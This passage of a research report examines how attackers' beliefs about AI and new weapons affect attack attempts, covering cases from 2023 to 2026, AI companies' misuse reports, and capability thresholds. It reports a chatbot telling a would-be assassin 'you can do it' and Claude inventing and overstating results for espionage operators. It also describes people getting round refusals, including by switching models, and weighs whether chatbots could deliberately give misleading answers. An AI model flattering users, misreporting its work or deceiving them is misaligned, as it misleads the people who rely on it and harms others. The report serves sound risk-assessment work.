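A low price helps most when it lets people repeat the whole task. An Islamic State operator could fly a drone, watch the video and try again that afternoon. If the drone crashed, the group lost a replaceable machine and learned something. Al-Qaeda's biological programme had a tiny budget, but Rauf Ahmed failed to obtain the starting material, so more than a year of work gave Zawahiri almost no information about whether the weapon would work.

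When most attempts fail, a group needs many of them to learn whether a new weapon works at all. A weapon that works 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 59 times in a row, so the group would need a run of failures that long for fairly strong evidence that the weapon never works. A group making 80 attacks a month could have that evidence in about three weeks, but one making a single full attempt a year would need 59 years. Smaller tests would shorten the wait only if they resembled the real attack.

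Fast feedback also has to come early enough to act on. The Halle attacker learned that his guns were unreliable almost as soon as he used them against people, when it was too late to repair or replace them. Thorough practice would have exposed the problem sooner, but the noise might have alerted the police. The Islamic State did not have to hide its practice in the same way, because it controlled territory and was already at war.

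A user can run code written with a chatbot's help and see whether it works, much as a drone flight shows whether the drone works. A chatbot's help with a biological weapon is harder to test. Like Rauf Ahmed's letters, it can describe a laboratory in detail before anyone has grown anything.

### Hindsight and selection

We can't tell from a plot's result alone whether the plotter was overconfident or innovative. Suppose 200 plotters each have a 10% chance of success. Half of them know this, and the other half believe their chance is 90%. About 90 in each half will fail. Calling every failed plotter overconfident would be wrong for about half of them, and would miss the ten or so overconfident plotters who succeeded by luck.

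For the September 11 plot, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first proposed hijacking ten planes, one of which he would land himself before giving a speech to the media. Bin Laden approved a smaller version. If police had arrested the hijackers in August 2001, the ten-plane plan might now be a standard example of terrorists' delusions, alongside Padilla's hydrogen bomb. The reputation of the Islamic State's drones also depended on timing. If Iraqi forces had had good jamming equipment in 2015, historians might describe the drones as an expensive gimmick.

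What people wrote before they knew the result is much better evidence, which is why Zawahiri's message is so useful. However, it shows what attracted him to the weapons, not how likely he thought he was to succeed. The Halle attacker's documents also give his aims without saying how likely he thought he was to achieve them. Without such estimates, we can say that these people were wrong about a weapon, but not how badly calibrated they were.

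Al-Qaeda's failure also has more than one possible explanation. Harmouch argues that the group had both the ambition and the technical capability for an attack, and that relentless pressure from the United States and its allies prevented one. Pita and Gunaratna put more weight on the difficulty of the work and on al-Qaeda's failure to recruit scientists with access to dangerous strains. Both explanations have some support. The biological programme ran for only about two and a half years before the invasion, while Aum took about four years between its first biological release and its first deaths from sarin. With more time, Sufaat might have made more progress. But American pressure had little to do with the programme's known setbacks before the invasion, and Rauf Ahmed's letters are hard to reconcile with the claim that al-Qaeda already had the technical capability.

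Some of the evidence for a more capable al-Qaeda is also weaker than it looks. Harmouch lists a toxin laboratory in London where British police found instructions for making ricin. Government scientists found no ricin there, but a colleague mistakenly told the police they had found traces. The instructions would probably have produced little or no poison. Pita and Gunaratna similarly say that the jihadist manuals available online offer useless procedures for a few toxins.

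The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Writers retell the stories of red mercury and the bucket on a rope because they are absurd, and military analysts study the Islamic State's drones because they worked. Neither set of cases includes plotters who followed plausible instructions, failed unnoticed and gave up, though this may be the most common form of false confidence in a new weapon.

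## Recorded uses of AI by attackers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, police have recovered chatbot conversations from attackers' devices, and AI companies have published accounts of users they banned. A conversation records what someone asked and when, before they knew how things would turn out. Investigators have rarely had such evidence about people who trusted a new weapon. These records are good evidence of whether a person used AI, but much weaker evidence of whether the person believed AI made the act feasible or whether it helped. News stories often merge these questions and treat a man who asked a chatbot about explosives as someone who could not have built a bomb without one.

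### Bombings and other violent plots

On 1 January 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and the explosion injured seven people. Police records show he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already public on the internet. The soldier's military training may have mattered more than the chatbot, but the records don't show how much each contributed. The writings police released were mostly about his grievances, not about what he thought AI could do.

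On 17 May 2025, a man died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. According to a federal complaint, records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched explosives that January. The complaint also alleged that a second man supplied him with explosive material and stayed at the bomber's home for about two weeks. The second man died in custody before a trial, so no court tested these allegations.

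Neither record shows that the attacker would have stayed at home without AI, which is what would make him a new entrant.

Broekaert and Webber's survey, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), reported a notable rise in incidents in which extremists had used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. Kempkey and colleagues, who cite the survey, see limited evidence that AI improved the outcome of attacks.

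The number of attacks involving AI could rise even if AI had no effect on violence. Suppose 40 people a year attempt attacks in some country, and the share of the public that regularly uses chatbots grows from 10% to 50%. If attackers use chatbots at the same rate as the public, the number of attacks involving AI grows from four to 20 while the total stays at 40. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, predicts many more attacks that involve AI, but doubts that AI will cause many more attacks or make them more successful.

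Some of the recorded uses had little to do with carrying out the violence. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The man suspected of starting the Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that he used it "to plan the arson". The images and the legal question might be signs of planning, but they are not instructions for starting a fire.

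In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia, Canada. The province plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That claim could succeed even if ChatGPT did not make the shooting easier.

The clearest record of a chatbot encouraging someone to think an attack was feasible is from 2021, although the court case ended in 2023. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he asked whether he could succeed even if the Queen was at Windsor, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can do it", according to The Algemeiner. The reply expressed almost exactly what Bandura called an efficacy expectation, but gave no practical help. Police arrested Chail before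 he reached her. He already had a target in mind when he asked, so the chatbot may have strengthened his confidence without being the source of it.

An expert quoted in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), an interview study, described chatbots that responded to talk of an attack by encouraging users to "follow your dreams", and thought this had led people to attack. The expert named no cases in the quotation, so the claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with what researchers know about sycophancy.

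*The handler was the app* (Ingram) describes a more extreme allegation, made in a US lawsuit. In September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas drove, armed, to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that he believed was carrying a robot body for Gemini, Google's chatbot. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later. His father alleges that Gemini gave him both the belief and the mission. Google says that Gemini identified itself as AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The case was still open in July 2026. If the allegation is true, a chatbot can give someone a motive as well as confidence, which goes beyond what researchers usually mean by perceived uplift.

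Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, also cites a tracker run by the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism. By July 2026, the tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. That total could include all the victims of an attacker whom a chatbot had only saved a week of reading, so it does not measure how many deaths AI caused.

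### Scientists who used Claude for dual-use biology

AI companies can see attempts that never become attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. Five of them involve biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons:

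| Research | What Claude contributed, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour |
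| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Help with a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with several design projects and with progress reports |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, though it had reasons for suspicion in some cases. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Both facts fit a weapons programme, but they also fit defensive research or ordinary secrecy. Anthropic adds that researchers may not know the real purpose of their work, as happened to many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

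The five had scientific training before they used Claude, and at least some had laboratories, so none looks like a new entrant. They are closer to the specialists who add most to the risk in Righetti's model, but they would add to it only if they or their employers wanted a weapon.

These users went to some trouble to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that served dozens of life scientists, the operator was back within days. This behaviour is better evidence of what they thought of AI than most statements would be, because people seldom take such trouble over a tool they consider useless. But they may have valued it for something quite modest, such as help with a grant application, which does not necessarily mean they thought AI makes a weapon feasible.

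Anthropic judged the amount of help case by case. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards confined this work to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic considered the uplift limited. The poxvirus application is more impressive because a newer model supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. That saves time for a scientist who can do the work, but the same document would be a false affordance for someone who can't, because it would look like most of a research project.

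In a separate check of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". The New York Times ran the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The word "possible" makes the headline defensible, but someone who read only the headline might assume that AI had become good enough for people to try building such weapons with it.

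*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. This does not contradict Anthropic's conclusion, which was about its own users in one period.

### Rockets and missiles in Yemen

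Intent is much clearer in a case from northern Yemen. Anthropic found a group there using Claude to write guidance software for three weapons projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version.

The users test-fired the guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests, and the company has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

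The scale of the group's ambition does not show that AI inspired it. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, had been firing long-range missiles at Israel since 2023. Anthropic does not say who the group worked for. It says the people in its weapons development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware, so they were not novices whom a chatbot had persuaded to start building rockets.

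AI probably did help the group, at least with the software, because Claude did work that would otherwise have required human engineers. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that for some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only scarce, highly trained experts could do before. The failed test is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because experienced rocket engineers have failures too, and the fault may have had nothing to do with the software.

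The users' quick return to Claude suggests that one visible failure did not destroy their trust in it, though they may have had nobody better to ask. They also had one copy of Claude review code that another had written, which might catch careless errors but could miss any misunderstanding the two copies shared. The second crew member in Skitka's flight simulator was a poor safeguard for a similar reason. A test flight is a far more independent check than review by a second copy.

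Anthropic does not say how the group divided its time, so we can't tell whether the more ambitious missiles took effort away from the rocket. If they did, and if the group could not have built them, its confidence may have delayed the rocket, the weapon it was most likely to finish.

### Espionage and extortion

In computer crime, some attackers have overrated AI's results and still gained from using it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude to target about 30 organisations, had it do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and broke into a small number of the organisations.

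Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and invented some results. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors would have become obvious almost at once, since a false password fails on first use, but an exaggerated claim about the value of stolen documents could go unnoticed until a person read them.

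Such errors could make the operators think a campaign was going better than it was, but the break-ins were real. An attacker who would have broken into one organisation without AI might break into four with it and believe the number was eight. Perceived uplift would then be well above actual uplift, but AI would still have quadrupled the number of break-ins.

By September 2026, according to Anthropic, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. One suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These thefts are some of the strongest evidence that AI has helped attackers. Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is informed, but there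 was no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. ShinyHunters was also an established criminal operation, so the case is weak evidence of how much AI helps beginners.

### What cybercriminals tell each other

Beginners are easier to find on criminal forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They sorted these into topics with software and read 3,203 of them closely.

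They chose which discussions to read at random, by topic, and by using a language model to find people writing code with AI. The model labelled 106 discussions as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, but when the researchers read the discussions, they found that its specific labels were almost always wrong. They also found that the discussions it picked were misleading when taken alone, because they over-represented the kind of use the researchers had prompted it to find.

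Forum users were excited about AI in 2023, but after experimenting with it, many became sceptical, especially about code. Skilled programmers said it saved them time on routine work, much of it legal. Beginners got little from it and were usually better off with the ready-made tools already circulating on the forums. Several users warned that someone who doesn't understand the code can't tell what has gone wrong or ask the AI to fix it.

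The trade in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted and built for crime, resembles the trade in red mercury, although at least one of the chatbots was real. One seller promised that anyone could carry out illegal activities without leaving home. Many people asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these products. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known example eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot, and complained that the media had made it sound like much more.

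The researchers then added data up to July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. From January, forum users widely adopted Claude for general programming, as legitimate companies had. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. Others announced they had finished a project with AI's help, then found they could not make money from it. Swindlers sold fake access to Claude, so some would-be criminals lost money because they believed AI would help them.

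A few established schemes did benefit from AI, including spam websites, networks of fake accounts and some romance scams. These already depended on automation and earned very little per attempt, so producing more text at lower cost was useful. Even there, the work was laborious and many users reported poor returns. In an announcement by GAIL, the University of Edinburgh's generative AI laboratory, Collier said that cybercriminals were experimenting with AI but that, as far as the researchers could tell, "it's not delivering them real benefits in their own work".

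Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes similar doubts in criminals' conversations studied by the criminologist Benoît Dupont, including complaints about frequent errors and functions that did not exist. Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers.

Forum posts are a poor measure of how much AI helped. Hughes and colleagues point out that people are very bad at estimating their own productivity gains, as METR's programmers were, and that anyone with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet about it. They argue that large gains would have left more evidence anyway, because sellers would advertise them and users could win status by demonstrating them. This argument is convincing for tools sold on forums, but less so for the organised groups and state spies in Anthropic's cases, who have no need to win status there.

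The posts are better evidence of opinion, and they suggest that many criminals corrected their first impressions within a year or two. Such impressions are easier to correct with code, because it either runs or doesn't. The study did not count how many people joined a forum because of AI and left disappointed, so it cannot show how much AI's reputation changed the attempt rate.

### What jihadists say about AI

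Researchers disagree about how much jihadists use AI. The full title of *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes the adoption rate as "relatively slow". Thomas Hegghammer, a historian of jihadism, wrote in an unpublished 2026 paper that jihadists in particular did not appear to be using generative AI, and suggested that they had no operational need for it. If he is right, the average jihadist perceives little uplift from AI, however capable it is.

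Islamic State's publications have promoted the use of AI. In 2025, Voice of Khorasan, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch, gave readers guidance on how to use it. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, describes the group as increasingly reliant on AI for propaganda and recruitment but worried about anonymity. Someone can therefore think AI is useful but avoid it for fear of being monitored. The magazine's advice shows that its editors took AI seriously, but not that readers followed the advice or that anyone came to see an attack as feasible because of it.

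Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, found some supporters of Islamic State and of far-right groups comparing their conversations with chatbots and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to DW. Sharing a subscription takes very little money and suggests curiosity more than commitment to a weapons project.

The best evidence of strong belief in AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of two Boko Haram factions, one aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings, published in July 2026. Both factions had used AI for weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks. They had units that questioned chatbots for commanders, and foreign jihadists had come to train selected leaders.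 In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told the news agency AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

Researchers could miss this use of AI partly because a commander's questions to a chatbot are private, unlike propaganda. Poor internet access is less of an obstacle than it seems, because only a few people in the organisation need a connection. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions to their superiors.

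The former members were enthusiastic about AI. One said, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Another, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A third compared the chatbot to "a human robot", according to ADF Magazine. The factions paid for subscriptions and assigned people to run the units, which supports these statements. Fighters who believe AI is accurate could also take more risks if they think it removes the need for careful testing.

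It is harder to say whether AI made the factions more dangerous. Interviewees credited it with more powerful bombs and with the idea of sending smaller units into battle. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. The group might have learned this from its losses without AI. Juelich did not measure the improvement and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Ingram notes that the evidence is testimony, unsupported by chat logs or forensic tests.

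One story does include a practical test. A commander asked a chatbot how fighters on motorcycles could cross the trenches around army bases. According to Ingram, the fighters then practised on their own trenches until they stopped falling in, and later captured a base. The practice makes it more believable that the method worked, but it also makes it harder to know how much the chatbot contributed.

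Some interviewees were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, although the factions had used AI only for conventional ones. The factions are organised and have money, violent intent and growing confidence in AI, which is the combination that would worry Righetti most. So far their use of AI looks more like the Islamic State's drone programme than Aum's laboratories, because they used it to improve weapons and tactics they already knew and could see the results quickly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the wider effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the Nigerian evidence well.

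### Cases that leave no record

AI companies cannot see what their users do with other tools. The virologists took some of their requests to another company's model after Claude refused them, and the group in Yemen had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, nobody monitors the conversations. Anthropic also suspects that careful attackers hide their purpose, so users who state a wish to do harm are often less sophisticated. Its records may therefore provide the clearest evidence of intent for the least capable attackers.

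Court cases cover an even narrower group of attackers. If police catch careless and talkative attackers more often, people who confided in a chatbot will be overrepresented at trial. AI use is also easier to see in a case than the use of a book or a conversation with a friend, because only the chatbot leaves a timestamped record on a phone.

People may overstate or understate how serious they were about a project. The Russian freelancers in another of Anthropic's weapons cases claimed defence ministry funding, which Anthropic could not verify. They may have believed their drone swarm would work, or they may have wanted to impress a client. A defendant has an incentive to seem less serious, and may say that he was only curious or that the chatbot talked him into it.

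Abandoned projects are probably the largest gap in the record. Righetti estimated that about 8% of would-be bioterrorists who put in a month's work would continue for a year. If AI's reputation persuaded 100 people to put in that first month, and the police noticed only projects that lasted a year, they would find at most about eight. Those eight would be unusually persistent, so an analyst who studied them would overestimate how well belief in AI survives failure. The other 92 might have left conversations on an AI company's servers, but the company has little reason to investigate someone who asked a few worrying questions and then stopped.

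## Measuring and influencing what attackers believe

A chat log can show what an attacker asked an AI model, but it rarely shows how likely he thought he was to succeed. AI companies can apply their safety rules without that information, because the rules depend mostly on what a model can do.

### Thresholds based on ability

The leading companies publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all define their thresholds for biological weapons by ability. Attempts come in only when the companies describe the resulting risk or decide whether to accept it:

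| | What defines the threshold | Closest reference to attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons | Users should not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks |
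| Google | The "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause severe harm | "historical incidence and severity of related events" |

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) says it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. Anthropic (2026) revised a separate threshold for novel weapons in May. A model now reaches it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, so this threshold also measures the model's ability.

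Anthropic's wording about users could in principle cover false confidence, since a person becomes more likely to cause harm if a chatbot persuades them to try. But it covers only harm that comes from using a company's products or stealing its models, so it excludes someone who starts a project after reading headlines about AI and then works from textbooks.

Google treats the risk from any model below its thresholds as acceptable. It considers past events only for models that reach a threshold, and those events reflect what earlier attackers believed. If AI's reputation doubled the rate of attempted attacks next year, the increase would be slow to appear in the historical record.

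OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that it could be 0.01% or all of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, those shares are 2,000 people and 20 million. At his baseline attempt rate, 2,000 people would make one attempt about every 17,000 years, while 20 million would make one about every 20 months. Even if OpenAI specified the share, we would still need the attempt rate to work out how likely an attack was.

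There are still good reasons to base thresholds on ability. A company can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but it can't find out what attackers think of a model nobody has used. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if tests of a model's capabilities can measure it, and those tests can't measure attackers' beliefs. In Righetti's risk model, extra attempts add little risk while hardly anyone can succeed. Extra attempts become more dangerous after an AI model crosses a threshold, when the company has to judge how much risk remains despite its safeguards.

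In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic starts from people who already attempt mass murder and considers how AI could increase the number of casualties. This approach fits attackers who switch to a deadlier weapon better than it fits new attackers. The company says it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skills, and cites Righetti's work on how AI might change the likelihood of attacks. But one of its main tests can't detect a change in the number of attempts. Volunteers had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic set its threshold at AI-assisted scores 2.8 times those of the group using only the internet. That ratio would be the same however many new attackers AI's reputation had attracted.

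Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift more broadly, as a boost to capability or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The extra harm could include attacks that nobody would have attempted without AI. But in practice the company looks at speed, scale and depth, which describe attacks already under way.

Because Anthropic focuses on ability, it also gives priority to jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that keep working across many questions and leave the model's abilities intact. Its reasoning is that a novice would probably need help for weeks or months. It is less concerned about jailbreaks that work briefly or make the answers worse. These priorities make sense for measured uplift, but a few forbidden answers, even poor ones, might convince someone that a weapon is feasible.

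### A study with harmless projects

Researchers can watch people decide whether to attempt a difficult but harmless task, since they can't ask them to decide whether to build a weapon. The design below is this report's own proposal, and its figures are illustrative.

The researchers would begin with an ordinary uplift trial. They would pay 200 people who can't sew to attempt a lined jacket. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half would also get a chatbot. A tailor who didn't know who had used AI would judge the results. A jacket is a suitable task because instructions are easy to find, much of the skill is tacit, and some mistakes don't show for weeks.

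The researchers would then recruit 1,000 other beginners and ask them to predict what share of each group in the trial had finished a jacket. The difference between a person's two predictions is their perceived uplift, which the researchers could compare with the measured uplift. The new recruits would also estimate their own chances, because someone may think AI helps most people but not expect to succeed themselves.

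Next, each person would choose between hemming a pair of trousers for $30, making a jacket for $300, and doing neither for $10. They would get the larger sums only if they succeeded. They would choose once on the assumption that they will have a chatbot and once on the assumption that they won't. A random draw would decide which choice they carry out. Comparing the two choices would separate new entrants from people who switch:

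| Choice with a chatbot | Choice without one | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | Neither | A new entrant |
| Jacket | Trousers | A switch to a harder project |
| Jacket | Jacket | Someone who would have tried anyway |

Suppose 60 people would choose the jacket with or without a chatbot. With a chatbot, another 50 would choose it instead of the trousers, and 40 more would choose it instead of doing neither. Belief in AI would then have raised the number of attempts at the jacket from 60 to 150. Righetti had no data for his assumption that attempts would double, and a figure like this would at least give him something to compare it with.

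People often say they will work hard and then don't, so participants should have to pay for the time they put in. Each person would receive $60 to spend on time in a sewing studio, at $2 an hour, and would keep whatever was left. After two weeks with or without the chatbot, they would estimate their chances again and could buy more hours, change projects or stop. The researchers could then see whether people stay confident after a first failure, such as a ruined sleeve. At the end, they would ask for predictions about a new jacket to find out whether the experience had a lasting effect.

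Paying for accuracy would discourage boasting. One method pays each person according to the squared error of their estimate:

*payment = $10 × (1 − (estimate − result)²)*

The result is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. Someone who believes they have a 20% chance can expect $8.40 for reporting 20%, but $6.80 for reporting 60%. The payment has to be small compared with the prize for the jacket, or some people would predict failure and then fail on purpose. The researchers could pay for accurate predictions about the first trial in the same way, using the share who finished as the result.

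Such a study could show how strongly a belief about AI draws ordinary people towards a difficult project and how successful those people are, but not how many people want to kill. Nobody in it would face prison or have to hide the work, and 1,000 volunteers might include only one or two with extreme faith in AI. Interviews with former members of violent groups, like those Juelich conducted in Nigeria, could help check whether the members weighed their chances in a similar way. But people who know how a plan turned out may misremember how confident they were.

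### Warnings that reach attackers

Asking people whether they think they could make a biological weapon with a chatbot would be cheaper, but the question might give someone the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011), meaning that drawing attention to an idea can make it more dangerous even if it was never secret. There are many ways to do harm, and a warning can help an attacker choose among them, as American warnings seem to have done for Zawahiri.

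The impact statement in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the study's main finding as a possible attention hazard. The researchers defend publishing it, arguing that hiding the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and delay governance, training and access controls. They left out operational detail and published combined results.

Warnings can also mislead officials and the public. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran used the term availability cascade for a "self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation". As people hear more about a danger, they find it more plausible and talk about it more. The sceptics who expect terrorists to keep using simple methods worry that this is happening with AI.

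*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to that worry. It describes how many media reports, often featuring chief executives and heads of think tanks, influenced public debate and led to government action. One early study had concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it involved only about ten students and had no comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI trials had comparison groups and found no significant gain. The paper concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns.

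That conclusion now looks wrong for written and computer-based tasks, where later studies found large gains. Some early warnings were therefore premature rather than wrong. An availability cascade explains why people believe something without good evidence, but the belief may still be true.

Attention hazards and availability cascades also involve different kinds of warning. Attackers can make more use of an accurate warning, because it points to something that works. An exaggerated warning is more likely to waste defenders' money, though it may also lead attackers into a project they can't finish.

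The case for warning people is that it can lead to safeguards. According to Peppin and colleagues, attention to biological risk was followed by government tests in the United States and Britain, provisions in the European Union's AI Act, and a 2023 US executive order. The order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Nobody knows how many attacks such measures have prevented. But once a capable attacker has thought of asking a model for help, a safeguard can still limit what the attacker gets from it, while staying silent about the risk can't.

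Keeping quiet about an idea is most useful before many people have heard of it. If only 1% of the people who might act on it know of it, publicity could multiply the number who do by up to 100, but if 90% already know, publicity can increase that number by at most a ninth. Newspapers and governments have discussed AI and biological weapons for years, so few people capable of such a project can still be unaware of the idea.

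Many of them may not believe it, though, so the content of a warning still matters. In the planning trial mentioned above, volunteers with Claude Opus 4 far outscored the internet group, but Anthropic also found that all of them made critical errors. A headline could accurately report either fact alone, but officials need both. An attacker who reads both should be less impressed than one who reads only about the higher scores.

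### Publishing weak results

Publishing a trial that finds little or no uplift might discourage some attackers, but the effect is probably small. Most attackers will never hear of the trial, and those who do can easily decide that the result applies only to old models. Even the forecasters who learned of the Active Site result changed their estimates of the risk only a little.

The sewing study could test this by showing half the participants the results of the first trial before they choose. Suppose 15% of people choose the jacket when they expect to have a chatbot, as in the example above, and seeing weak results lowers that to 10%. The researchers would need about 700 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they would have to recruit more than the original 1,000.

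Any discouragement could also wear off when a later model does better. News that AI can suddenly do something it couldn't before might even attract more interest than it would have if researchers had never published the weak result. Someone who sees the results improve each year may decide to wait for the next model. That would give defenders more time, but the person would start with a better tool.

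If a company published weak results and withheld strong ones, people would learn to treat a missing result as a sign that the model gives attackers strong help. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 models give strong help, and companies withhold all of those results. They publish results for three-quarters of the other 700 and leave 175 unpublished simply because they don't get around to them. Of the 475 models without published results, 300 give strong help. Anyone who knew this and saw no result for a new model should put the chance that it gives strong help at 63%, not 30%.

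A fixed timetable reduces that problem. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months and says it will disclose the existence of every redaction, including those made for public safety. One numbered section of its February report contains only a notice that the company removed the text, so readers know something is missing but not what it is. But the timetable also means the company must report bad news, at least in outline.

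Announcing safeguards can draw attackers' attention to a model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer rule out the need for stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. Regulators and researchers needed to know that, but an attacker could have taken it as a sign that the model was worth using.

### Misleading answers as a safeguard

A chatbot could also influence attackers' beliefs by giving deliberately wrong answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that plausible but misleading answers may deter people better than refusals. Users can easily recognise a refusal, and determined ones may look for another route. A misleading answer could make them more confident while they spend their effort on an approach that won't work.

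The paper presents this as an observation, but its main results include no experiment comparing the two. It does report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure comes from what people happened to write about their work, so it is only a rough measure of how well refusals work.

Bad advice misled novices in the Active Site trial, which suggests that deliberately wrong answers could mislead attackers. But those novices weren't trying to catch the chatbot in a lie, and a suspicious attacker might be. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, where people could use several models, about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the models' answers. A deliberate error would be much easier to notice if other models gave the correct answer, and no company controls what its competitors' models output or what people run on their own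 computers.

A misleading answer works by raising perceived uplift while lowering real uplift, so calling it a deterrent is also slightly wrong. It could save lives if the user would otherwise have carried out a stabbing. But if the user would have given up after a refusal, the misleading answer keeps them working with dangerous materials. The company would rarely know which kind of user it was dealing with.

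Giving wrong answers to suspected attackers would mostly mislead honest users. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot sensitive biology questions, and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that identifies nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would mislead about 100,000 honest people, or roughly 11,000 for each attacker it identifies. Students and scientists who get a refusal can look elsewhere, but those who get a believable wrong answer may use it, which could hurt someone in a laboratory or a hospital.

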